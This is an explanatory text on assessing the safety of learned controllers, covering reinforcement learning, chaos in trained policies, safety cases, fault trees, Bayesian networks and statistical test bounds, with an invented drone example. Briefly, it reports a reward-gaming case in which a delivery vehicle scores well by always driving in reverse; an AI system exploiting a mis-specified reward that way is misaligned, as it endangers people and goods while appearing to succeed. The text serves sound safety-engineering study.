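# Assessing the Safety of Learned AI Controllers: Fault Trees, Control-Structure Analysis and Success Modelling

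## What a learned controller is and what a safety assessment must show

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or the software that steers a warehouse robot. Engineers have traditionally written the rules of such programs by hand. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, and is usually a neural network whose numerical settings, called weights, a training program adjusts until the results are good. This lets engineers automate tasks for which nobody knows how to write the rules, but it takes away the explainable, traceable design that safety engineers rely on. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that conventional aviation assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of the design and trace each low-level detail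 back to a requirement, but nobody can do that for thousands of trained weights.

### The control loop and reinforcement learning

Every controller of this kind works in a loop: it measures the state of the thing under control, issues a command, and measures again to pick up the result. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the loop in two lines:

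$$u_k = \pi(x_k, r_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $r_k$ is the target, $u_k$ is the command, and $w_k$ is any outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The function $f$ describes the physics, and $\pi$ is the controller, also called the policy. Each command helps determine the next state, so an error at one step affects the steps after it, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph does not change the next photograph.

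A heating controller for a house might read the indoor and outdoor temperatures every quarter of an hour and set the boiler's output. A programmer could write a rule that switches the boiler on below 20 degrees. In reinforcement learning, the designer instead specifies a reward, perhaps one that subtracts a point for each degree away from 20 and a little more for gas burned. A training program then tries out boiler settings, usually in a simulated house, and makes those that lead to better scores more likely. Because a house warms slowly, the benefit of a setting chosen at five in the morning might not appear until seven, so training aims at the total reward over time, usually with a discount on later rewards. After many simulated winters, the learned policy may well start the boiler before anyone wakes, although no one wrote that rule.

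Much of the method's appeal is that the designer doesn't need to know the physics of the house, but the method comes with no guarantee. In their comparison of method families, Schoellig and colleagues list proofs of stability or of staying within limits for several approaches that start from an explicit model. For reinforcement learning without a model, they list the guarantees as "none intrinsic". The reward can also be wrong. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, give the example of a delivery vehicle that scores well by always driving in reverse, which could endanger the goods on board.

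### Four sources of variable behaviour

People often call learned controllers unpredictable. The word covers at least four different things, and an engineer would deal with each of them differently.

Some policies pick their actions partly at random. Training by trial and error needs this, because a heating controller that always repeated one setting would never find a better one. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes removing the randomness after training as common practice, because random controllers lack robustness, safety and traceability. Generative policies, a newer family of robot controllers, still use randomness after training. They learn from demonstrations and build each action by refining a fresh vector of random noise. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (Patil, Biza and colleagues, 2026) took such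 policies and, without retraining them, replaced the fresh noise with one well-chosen constant vector. Performance improved on 46 of 51 tasks, by as much as 79 percentage points in simulation. Engineers can therefore turn off this kind of randomness, and doing so sometimes improves performance. If they leave it on, they can still make decisions reproducible. *Retriever* (2026), a framework for composing robot software, treats a policy that samples its actions as a deterministic function with random numbers as an extra input, so anyone who records those numbers can replay the decision.

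Sensitivity to small changes in input is harder to remove. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers with three algorithms on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a two-legged figure run, in simulators with no randomness. They then shifted the starting state very slightly and measured how fast the original and shifted runs drew apart. The gap grows roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, so the runs converge again if $\lambda$ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. On the four more complex tasks, all three algorithms produced positive exponents. In one walking task, changing the angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees made the runs diverge after about 50 steps, with a wide spread in total reward. On the three simplest tasks, two of the algorithms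 produced stable behaviour and the third, Dreamer V3, produced mild chaos. With no commands the exponent was zero, so the sensitivity came from the controllers. Divergence is not harmful in itself, and under Dreamer V3 the pole on its cart wandered within a region that still earned high reward. But it prevents engineers from forecasting a long run from approximate measurements, which are all that real sensors supply.

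Retraining, unlike noise or sensitivity, changes the program itself. The FAA separates "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps adapting in use. The agency expects developers to put each new release of a learned system through assurance. Nobody can qualify every version of a system that adapts in use, so its assurance has to address the learning process, which the agency regards as a research topic. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured how much a single update can change during training on Atari video games. In a typical run with DQN, a standard algorithm, one update altered the preferred action in about 10% of all game states. Many of those changes may be between actions of nearly equal value, and the figure describes training in progress, not a small update to a finished controller. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a small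 training step makes only a small difference to behaviour.

Finally, the surroundings can change while the controller stays the same. If the house gets new windows or a tenant puts a sofa in front of the radiator, the controller's commands have different effects and its sensor readings fall in ranges that were rare in training. This gap between training and use is usually called distribution shift. Developers guard against it by stating the operating conditions, the range of situations for which the controller is approved, and the FAA wants them to consider that range over the whole life of the product. However, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of applications that involve people and scarce data, describes a central challenge in which significant changes in the environment may force a team to redesign and redeploy its algorithm, which can mean retraining the controller.

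### Deterministic and still hard to predict

Switch off the random draws and stop the training, and a fixed mathematical function remains. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, spells out what follows. The same input always produces the same output, so a wrong answer is wrong every time. Pai calls such errors systematic. A failure probability still makes sense, but the chance in it comes from the world:

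$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 for inputs that the network gets wrong and 0 for the rest, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often the input $x$ occurs. If the heating controller misjudges windless, foggy mornings at minus three, it misjudges all of them, so its failure rate is the frequency of such mornings.

This lets a safety engineer reproduce any failure and study it. But a successful test shows that the controller handled the input tested, and in a loop as sensitive as the simulated walker's it may show little about other inputs. Strict repeatability also takes some care in practice. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) identifies parallel hardware as a place where that order varies. A difference in the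 last decimal place is usually harmless, but in a chaotic loop it could be enough to make two runs diverge.

"Non-deterministic" is therefore a poor label for learned controllers in general. It fits a policy that samples its actions, or one running on hardware that can vary the order of operations. For a frozen network with fixed execution, the problem is instead that nobody can work out in advance what it will do across all its inputs. Official documents are inconsistent on this point. The FAA's roadmap describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic" and a few pages later calls for test tools suited to "the stochastic nature of AI".

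### Hazard, risk and the safety case

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) gives the example of a canister of gas under high pressure. The pressurised gas is the hazard, and a violent rupture would be the accident. A stronger wall lowers the risk, and a relief valve lowers it further. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, and regulators accept a higher likelihood when the harm is less severe. In civil aviation, Pai notes, a failure with minor effects may occur up to once in a thousand flight hours, and the limit is stricter for worse effects.

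A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, stress that the argument holds only for a specific application in a defined environment. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail people, while the same robot in a factory mainly needs a reliable way for maintenance staff to disable it. They also explain that older safety work concentrated on failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. Growing autonomy has led engineers to examine the intended function as well. This is especially important for learned controllers, because a frozen network can output a dangerous command even when every component is working and every calculation is correct.

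Even a small example shows how hard it is to gather good evidence. Imrie and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled vehicle to reach a goal before its energy ran out, in a space with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones. They set three requirements: reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in no more than 10% of missions. They judged whole missions because it is hard to call a single wheel-speed command safe or unsafe on its own. Over 500 missions with random layouts, the vehicle reached the goal 60.8% of the time, spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 5.4% of missions. In 250 missions that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, the figures were 57.6%, 23.5 steps and 7.6%. The researchers concluded that the vehicle missed the first two requirements there and that the team should revisit its training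 and test plans.

The drop in success rate is small enough to be chance in 250 missions, but time in unsafe zones rose by half, which the general test had not indicated. The passing result on unsafe zones is also weaker than it looks, because the requirement limits the time on each mission and the test results are averages. With an average of 15.5, many missions could still be well over 20.

### Safety-I, Safety-II and the argument of Bragg and Habli

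There is a long-running disagreement about whether safety evidence should focus on failures or successes. The terms for the two positions come from air traffic management, in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation safety organisation. Safety-I defines safety as a state in which "as few things as possible go wrong", so its practitioners look for failures, find their causes and remove them. Safety-II aims for a state in which "as many things as possible go right". If one operation in 10,000 fails, its practitioners ask how the other 9,999 succeeded, and their answer is that people keep adjusting their work to the conditions. On this view, the everyday variation that makes success possible also occasionally causes accidents. The white paper recommends combining the two approaches and keeping most existing methods.

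EUROCONTROL argues against relying on Safety-I alone because, in its view, this older approach assumes that an analyst can understand a system by taking it apart and that each part either works or fails. Fault trees, which break an unwanted event down into combinations of simpler failures, depend on both assumptions.

Bragg, an engineer at the missile maker MBDA, and Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, applied this argument to reinforcement learning. They observe that most safety standards deal with systems that give the same output for the same input and starting state. The safety case for such a system relies on predictions made during design and holds as long as those predictions are correct. A system that learns undermines those predictions because it may make different decisions tomorrow than it does today. Designers cannot foresee all its failure modes, so constraints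 fixed at design time cannot assure its safety throughout its life. Traditional methods were also developed for hardware, and engineers tend to apply them only before deployment. A reinforcement learner, however, adjusts to feedback much as people do in their daily work. Bragg and Habli conclude that its safety should rest on its ability to avoid or adapt to hazardous conditions, and that people or software should keep updating its safety case during operation.

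This argument relies heavily on comparing the learned controller to a person. The EUROCONTROL white paper accepts that works-or-fails reasoning is valid for technological components, but objects to it for people and organisations. Bragg and Habli need the learned controller to be treated like a person in this respect, and they argue that it should be because it keeps adapting. That is a good reason for a controller that learns in use, but it does not apply to a frozen network, whose program does not change. A weaker objection still applies to a frozen network, because its designers may be unable to list the ways in which it goes wrong. The FAA warns that failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from the ways a part can fail and traces the consequences, is difficult for learned systems because the anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable.

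Bragg and Habli then outline a safety case as a diagram of claims. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, given definitions of "acceptably", the system and its environment. The diagram places four claims below this one, and the table applies them to a heating controller that updates its own policy every night.

| Claim | Meaning | Heating example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe configuration | The system's present behaviour is safe | Today's policy keeps the water below scalding temperature |
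| Safe reconfiguration | A change in response to reward or punishment adds no new hazardous behaviour | Tonight's update still keeps the water below that temperature |
| Safe transition | If no safe change is available, the system can move safely towards its fail-safe state | The boiler hands over without overheating on the way |
| Fail-safe state | A limited, pre-defined mode prevents or reduces harm | A plain thermostat with a fixed maximum takes over |

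At any moment the system should be in one of these four conditions, so if each is safe, the system is always safe. If the argument for any one of them is incomplete, so is the argument for the top claim. Bragg and Habli don't complete the argument for any of the four. They mark safe configuration as undeveloped and expect tests and checks, some of them at run time, to support it. They place evidence for the other three outside the scope of their paper.

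Some of that evidence would be hard to get. To move to a fail-safe state, the system must detect that it is no longer operating safely. Bragg and Habli want "leading indicators", warning signs that appear before an accident, but concede that defining them depends on being able to understand and explain what the controller does. Limits on learning would make analysis easier but, in their view, might also stop the system from finding the safest course of action. They leave open how far to constrain learning and whether a system should ever revise its own safety case.

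Imrie and colleagues class the 2018 argument as high-level theory and propose a six-stage procedure instead. Each stage produces part of a safety argument and the evidence for it. They demonstrated the procedure on a simulated vehicle, which performed poorly near the obstacle. That result counts in the procedure's favour because it shows that the procedure can produce evidence against a system. But the procedure mainly suits a policy whose training ends before deployment. It partly supports safe configuration and does much less for a controller that changes itself in use.

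Bragg and Habli's appeal to Safety-II therefore gives a structure for the safety argument but no method for discovering that problems occur 0.2 metres from an obstacle. Several methods aim to find such problems. Some trace harm back through failures, some examine commands that would be unsafe in a given context, and some, such as the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, model how a system normally succeeds. The rest of the text examines which kind of analysis finds the hazards of a learned controller and which, possibly a different one, supports a justified claim that the controller is safe.

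## How fault trees and related failure analyses work

Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its possible causes. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates the method to 1961, when engineers used it to look for possible faults in a missile launch control system. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) is a manual written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) updates it for spacecraft and launchers.

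### Building the tree

The unwanted event at the head of the diagram is called the top event, and the analyst has to define it exactly. If a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours, the top event is that two pumps fail to start or fail to keep running for that time. Each tree covers one top event and includes only the causes that the analyst considers realistic. Even a complicated machine may need few trees. Analysts drew three for the Minuteman missile, covering an inadvertent programmed launch, accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch.

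Below the top event, the analyst writes its immediate causes, then the immediate causes of those. If no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. The analyst deals with the tap before moving upstream to causes such as a burst main in the street. NASA recommends these small steps because jumping straight to the likely cause can miss others in between.

A gate joins each event to its causes. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough. For example, a valve is closed if its hardware fails, somebody closes it by mistake or a test requires it. Under an AND gate, all the causes must be present. For example, a system powered by two fuel cells and a battery loses power only if all three fail.

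The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. NASA advises stopping where good failure data exist. A valve can have more than a hundred parts, but engineers have failure records for valves and hardly any for the parts, so breaking the valve down further would make the tree more detailed but less accurate.

### Probabilities and the independence assumption

For hardware, the probability of a basic event usually comes from a failure rate $\lambda$, the expected number of failures per hour. The probability that the part has failed by time $t$ is

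$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t,$$

where the approximation is good if $\lambda t$ is below 0.1. This formula requires a constant rate, meaning that the part does not wear out and has no early defects. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (2013) describes that as the most common assumption in fault tree work. Some parts can fail without anyone noticing until the next inspection. For these, the useful number is the share of time they spend broken, which is roughly half of $\lambda$ times the interval between tests. Jahanian works through a valve that fails 1.5 times per million hours and has a test once a year. At any given moment, the probability that it is out of action is about 0.0066.

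The gates then combine these numbers:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A), \qquad P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

The term $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ has occurred. If the two events are independent, it equals $P(B)$, and the analyst can multiply $P(A)$ by $P(B)$ to get the probability that both occur.

The assumption of independence can be badly wrong in practice, because identical pumps may share a manufacturing flaw, a harsh environment or a technician who misaligns them all. NASA gives an example with three redundant components, each with a failure probability of 0.001. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, it is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times higher. Engineers call this common cause failure, and NASA wants analysts to add it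 to the tree as a separate event wherever a design relies on identical active parts. NASA also treats a top event probability of one in a billion or less as a sign that the analyst has missed a more likely route to the event.

### A worked example: a drone and its monitor

The following example is constructed, and its numbers are invented. A delivery drone has a distance sensor, a learned controller that steers by it, and a run-time monitor, which is a simpler program that can stop the drone when an obstacle is too close. The monitor has a sensor of its own. Each time the drone approaches an obstacle, the main sensor fails with probability 0.001 (event $S$), the learned controller gives a wrong command with probability 0.01 (event $C$), and the monitor fails to step in with probability 0.02 (event $M$). The drone collides if the sensor or the controller fails and the monitor also fails:

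$$P\big((S \text{ or } C) \text{ and } M\big) = (0.001 + 0.01 - 0.00001) \times 0.02 \approx 0.00022$$

An analyst can reach the same figure through the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest groups of basic events that together cause the top event. Here they are $\{S, M\}$ and $\{C, M\}$, with probabilities 0.00002 and 0.0002, which add up to 0.00022. The sum overstates the risk because it double-counts the cases in which both sets occur, but the error is small when the basic events are rare. Each set contains two events, so no single failure can cause a collision.

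Now suppose the manufacturer saves weight by removing the monitor's own sensor and having it read the main one. The monitor still fails for its own reasons with probability 0.02, but it also fails whenever the shared sensor does. The condition for a collision becomes ($S$ or $C$) and ($M$ or $S$). The two halves are not independent, because a broken sensor ($S$) satisfies both. An analyst who treats them as independent multiplies 0.01099 by 0.02098, gets 0.00023, and wrongly concludes that the collision probability has barely changed.

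The cut sets give the right answer. In a standard procedure that Jahanian describes, the analyst starts at the top and replaces each gate with its inputs, adding a row for each alternative under an OR gate. This produces $\{S, M\}$, $\{S, S\}$, $\{C, M\}$ and $\{C, S\}$. The second is just $\{S\}$. Since $S$ is sufficient alone, the sets that pair it with something else are redundant, which leaves $\{S\}$ and $\{C, M\}$:

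$$P = 0.001 + 0.0002 - 0.0000002 \approx 0.0012$$

| | Separate sensors | Shared sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal cut sets | {S, M} and {C, M} | {S} and {C, M} |
| Collision probability | 0.00022 | 0.0012 |
| Same, with a controller that errs a tenth as often | 0.00004 | 0.00102 |

The shared sensor makes a collision more than five times as likely. It also changes which improvements are worth making. A controller that is ten times better removes about 80% of the risk with separate sensors but only 15% with a shared one. In real fault trees, too, a few contributors often dominate. In Jahanian's example of an industrial safety function with seven basic events, a pair of valves accounts for about 95% of the failure probability.

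Fault tree software handles a shared part correctly only if the analyst gives its failure the same name everywhere. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) states that all basic events in a fault tree are independent except repeated ones, which are physically the same event. If the drone's analyst enters "sensor fails" under one name for the controller and another for the monitor, the software will treat one failure as two independent failures.

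### Failure mode and effects analysis and event trees

Other methods work forwards, from cause to consequence. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects of each failure. NASA's example has two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. About 90% of failures are open circuits, which are harmless while the other amplifier works. Another 5% are short circuits, which bring down the system, and the analyst cautiously assumes that the remaining 5% do too. The probability that a single failure brings down the system is therefore 0.0002. If every failure counted as fatal, it would be 0.002.

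FMEA would immediately expose the drone's shared sensor, but it would miss the combination of a controller error and a monitor failure because it covers one fault at a time. Joining several FMEA tables does not solve this, since they lack the logical relations between causes that a fault tree contains.

An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. In the drone example, an obstacle appears, and the controller either avoids it (0.99) or does not (0.01). If it does not, the monitor either stops the drone (0.98) or fails (0.02). The probability that both fail is 0.0002. Large studies combine event trees with fault trees, using a fault tree to calculate the probability of each branch. According to NASA, a study of a system like the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

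### Why a success tree adds no information

Given EUROCONTROL's case for studying what goes right, it might seem enough to redraw the tree with success at the top. Engineers do sometimes draw such success trees. They swap every AND with an OR and replace every failure with its absence. The drone with separate sensors avoids a collision if the sensor and controller both work, or if the monitor works:

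$$\text{no collision} = (\text{not } S \text{ and not } C) \text{ or not } M$$

The probability of success is 1 minus 0.00022, or 0.99978. The success tree also yields the smallest sets of failures whose prevention guarantees safety. In this design, the engineer can prevent either $M$ alone or both $S$ and $C$. With a shared sensor, the engineer must prevent $S$ and either $M$ or $C$. These sets are useful to a designer, but they can be derived algebraically from the fault tree. NASA analyses a pair of valves both ways and gets a failure probability of 0.0008 from the failures and a success probability of 0.9992 from the successes, but the second calculation takes much more work.

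NASA prefers to model failures because people agree more readily that a crash is a failure than on what makes an aircraft a success. Success also tends to involve continuous quantities, such as speed and range, which don't fit a model built from events that either happen or don't. According to the handbook, partial failures, such as a valve that opens halfway, are hard to model for the same reason. Success modelling differs mainly in that it aims to represent this graded variation, along with timing and feedback.

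Variation alone can cause a collision. Suppose the drone flies at 10 metres per second and detects a wall 14 metres ahead. Full braking stops it in 10 metres, which leaves 4 metres, or 0.4 seconds, for delays. The manufacturer therefore allows the sensor and the controller up to 0.2 seconds each. If a tailwind within the approved range lengthens the braking distance to 11.1 metres, the sensor takes 0.2 seconds and the controller takes 0.15, the drone needs 14.6 metres and hits the wall, although every part was within its limits and no basic event occurred. An analyst could add this case to the tree with a conditional gate, which NASA uses for a rubber seal that fails below a critical temperature, but would first have to notice that delay and wind interact.

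An ordinary AND gate also ignores the order of failures. If the monitor breaks after it has landed the drone, nothing happens, but if it breaks before the controller makes a mistake, the drone may crash. Feedback is even harder to represent. When one system sends commands and another sends measurements back, NASA tells analysts to cut the loop, because otherwise a system would appear in the tree as a cause of its own failure. This makes sense for finding which part broke, but for a learned controller it removes the process that made the simulated walkers in Young and Pugeault's experiments diverge.

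### The trouble with "controller gives wrong output"

The drone's fault tree treats the learned controller much like a valve, as a single event with a probability of 0.01. The arithmetic works, but this event differs from an ordinary basic event in several ways.

A fault need not involve a broken part. NASA distinguishes failures from faults with the example of a drawbridge that opens at the wrong moment because its attendant gave the command. The bridge did not fail, since it obeyed, but its opening was a fault, which an analyst can trace back to the attendant. If a learned controller gives a dangerous command from good sensor readings, the analyst has no earlier fault to trace it back to, and the program is running as its training left it.

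The hardware that runs a learned controller can also fail. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks Within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024) imitated memory errors by flipping bits in the weights of two driving systems in a simulator. With OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, the car left its lane in 10% of runs with no fault, 23.4% of runs after flips in randomly chosen weights, and 62.5% when the flips hit the 50 weights with the most influence on accuracy. None of the fault-free runs met the study's definition of a hazard, which required a larger departure from the lane or an unsafe following distance. Memory errors of this kind make good basic events in a fault tree because they have a physical cause and a rate that engineers can measure. However, a tree that listed only hardware faults would omit the lane departures that occurred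 without any fault.

Fault trees can include harm caused partly by a component that works correctly. Jahanian describes a leaking gas pipe in which a safety valve closes as it should. Pressure then builds behind the valve, and if a relief valve sticks, the pipe bursts and the gas explodes. The safety valve's closing is one of the causes, and representing it takes a NOT gate, which the original method lacked and analysts still debate. Some tools drop the working component from the cut set, which in his example changes the result only from 0.0025 to 0.0026. But this analysis depends on knowing precisely what a closed valve does, and no one has a comparable description of everything a learned controller does when it is working.

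A second difference is that, by Pai's formula, the 0.01 changes with the controller's environment, for example if the drone moves from farmland to a city full of overhead wires. Records from similar parts are useful for valves but are weak evidence here, because one round of retraining can produce a controller with different errors.

Context matters in another way too, because a command is rarely wrong in itself. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, gives the example of an airbag, whose release is a hazard during ordinary driving and whose failure to release is a hazard in a collision. Similarly, "turn ten degrees left" may be right at one moment and fatal at the next. An event that depends on context is also unlikely to be independent of the other events in the tree. Suppose that 5% of the drone's approaches to obstacles take place in low sun, and that its controller errs in 20% of these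 and never otherwise. Suppose too that the monitor uses a camera, and fails in 40% of low-sun approaches and never otherwise. The averages are still 0.01 and 0.02, exactly as before. But the probability that both fail is now

$$0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.004,$$

which is 20 times the 0.0002 that comes from multiplying the averages. Even with separate sensors, the drone is now more dangerous than the version with a shared one.

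Finally, the event "misjudges overhead wires" can't be broken down into failures of smaller parts. The computer that runs a controller can be analysed this way. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* includes a fault tree for an industrial control computer, gives a failure probability of 0.22 after 400,000 hours, and identifies the processors as the most critical components. But OpenPilot's trained network has 5.8 million weights, and nobody could point to the ones whose failure would produce that misjudgement. With a valve, the analyst stops at a level where data exist and could go deeper if necessary. With a learned controller, the step-by-step search for immediate causes has to end at the controller itself, even though it is the component that most needs this analysis.

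NASA has a similar problem with human error. Its analyses include errors of omission, such as skipping a step in a procedure, but generally leave out errors of commission, in which someone does something unforeseen, because the range of possible actions is almost unlimited. A learned controller's wrong commands are similarly open-ended, but analysts can hardly leave them out, because issuing commands is the controller's sole function.

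Analysts can partly solve this by dividing the event by context instead of by component. The drone's analyst could replace "controller gives wrong output" with events such as "low sun, and the controller misses the obstacle" and "overhead wire, and the controller misses it". Each of these is specific enough for a test team to measure, but the list still covers only situations that somebody thought of. Imrie and colleagues found their vehicle's weakness near the obstacle by running missions there, and breaking the policy down into parts would not have led them to it.

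The rest of the tree is just as useful. The finding about the shared sensor holds despite the doubtful error rate, because the sensor alone contributes 0.001 to the collision probability whether the controller errs once in a hundred approaches or once in a thousand.

### Dynamic fault trees and Bayesian networks

Many of these complaints arguably apply only to basic fault trees. *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Grimstad and Morozov, 2024) describes dynamic fault trees, which add gates for behaviour over time. One gate requires failures to happen in a given order, another makes certain parts fail when a trigger fails, and a third models the switch to spare parts. With the first, the drone's analyst can state that a monitor failure matters only if it comes before the controller's error.

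Dynamic fault trees take more computation to solve. Analysts usually convert them into Markov chains, which model a system that moves between states with known probabilities. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts, so 30 parts that each either work or fail already have more than a billion combinations. Schilling (2015), in *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization*, writes that the conversion also loses much of what makes fault trees useful, including proper cut set analysis. He proposes instead extending fault tree logic with operators for order and simultaneity, which produces a list of minimal failure sequences that an engineer can read like cut sets.

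*Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking of Smart Building Maintenance using Fault Maintenance Trees* (2018) describes an extension for graded wear, in which basic events pass through several levels of deterioration and a gate lets the failure of one part make others wear faster. This suits boilers and pumps, which deteriorate in known stages. A frozen policy does not wear out, and how far off its output is depends on the situation at that moment.

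Bayesian networks handle dependence most fully. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Variables can have more than two values, so a command can be good, marginal or dangerous. The drone's analyst can add a variable for the light, draw arrows from it to the controller and the monitor, enter the 20% and 40% failure rates, and get the correct 0.004. An ordinary Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so to model feedback the analyst has to copy the variables for each moment in time and link each copy to the next. This is manageable for a few coarse states but quickly becomes unwieldy for a drone with continuous speed, position and wind.

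Failure-based methods can therefore represent order, dependence, a few grades of performance and, to a limited extent, feedback. They still have no way to discover the situations in which a learned controller errs. The Bayesian network gets the low-sun case right only after someone has thought of low sun and measured both failure rates in it.

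## Estimating how often a learned controller fails

The drone's fault tree used an invented probability of 0.01 that the learned controller gives a wrong command. Such probabilities are hard to estimate from operating records, even for control software without machine learning. In a 2026 conference paper reviewing incident reports from US nuclear plants, Liu, Ma and Lane write that the reliability of digital control systems remains hard to quantify, partly because operating experience is limited and failure categories are inconsistent. Engineers therefore have to estimate the probability by testing the controller.

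### Weighting failure rates by conditions of use

In Pai's formula, the failure probability is the combined frequency of all the inputs that the network gets wrong. Nobody can list those inputs, so engineers sort situations into groups, measure the failure rate $p_i$ in each group, and multiply it by the share $w_i$ of operations that fall into that group:

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

The list of shares is the operating profile. Suppose the drone's controller gives a wrong command on 0.1% of its approaches to an obstacle in clear air, 1% in rain and 20% in fog. The manufacturer sells the drone to delivery companies in an inland town and a foggy coastal town.

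| Condition | Failure rate | Share inland | Contribution | Share on the coast | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air (easy) | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 70% | 0.07% |
| Rain (moderate) | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Fog (hard) | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 10% | 2.00% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.38% | 100% | 2.27% |

The same controller fails six times as often in the coastal town as in the inland one. Fog causes about half of the failures inland and almost nine-tenths on the coast.

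Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which seeks out hard cases to find and fix faults, from acceptance testing, which imitates actual use to estimate how often the system will fail. A team that tested the drone equally often in clear air, rain and fog would see about 7% of its tests fail. That figure is wrong for both towns, but the team could still use the results because the formula only needs the failure rate within each group. Counting faults is a poor substitute for this calculation. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

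The team also has to allow for luck in its tests. Suppose it ran $n_i = 10{,}000$ tests in each condition and saw 10, 100 and 2,000 failures. The standard error of the weighted rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}}$$

For the inland town, the standard error is 0.03 percentage points. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives a 95% upper bound of 0.43%. For the coast, the bound is 2.35%. These bounds cover only chance variation in the tests. If the company planned for the inland town and then flew on the coast, the true rate would be five times the inland bound, and running more tests would not help. Where the shares are uncertain, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. For a town where fog might affect 1% to 10% of approaches, the estimated failure rate is between about 0.4% and 2.3%.

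Coarse groups can also hide differences in failure rate. The 20% for fog might be an average of 5% in mist and 60% in dense fog, so a place with the same share of foggy days but thicker fog would have a higher failure rate. Finer groups reduce this problem but need more tests and better weather records.

The controller's commands also affect the mix of situations it encounters. A retrained policy that flies closer to buildings will encounter more tight corners, even in the same town and weather. It therefore makes sense to define the profile by things the controller cannot influence, such as weather and street layout, and to count a whole approach or mission as one trial, as Imrie and colleagues did.

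### The limit on what failure-free testing can show

Many safety targets are so strict that a good controller should finish its tests without a single failure. That result does not show that the failure probability is zero. If the controller fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, then the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

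$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 300 trials without a failure, the exact limit is 0.99% and the approximation gives 1%. One failure during the run raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

In civil aviation, the target for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion per hour, which regulators also express as "not expected to occur in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type" (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*). With each flight hour as a trial, showing this by testing alone takes three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, which is 342,000 years for one aircraft or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. AI engineers may be content with correct answers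 94% of the time, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million (Bye, 2026, *AI and Operational Boundaries*). By the same calculation, showing that rate takes three million trials without a failure.

Simulation makes such counts possible. A thousand computers, each running a flight simulator a thousand times faster than real time, would simulate three billion hours in about four months. But the bound would apply only to the simulated world. If the simulator contains no overhead wires, its results cannot show how the controller would handle them, however many hours it runs.

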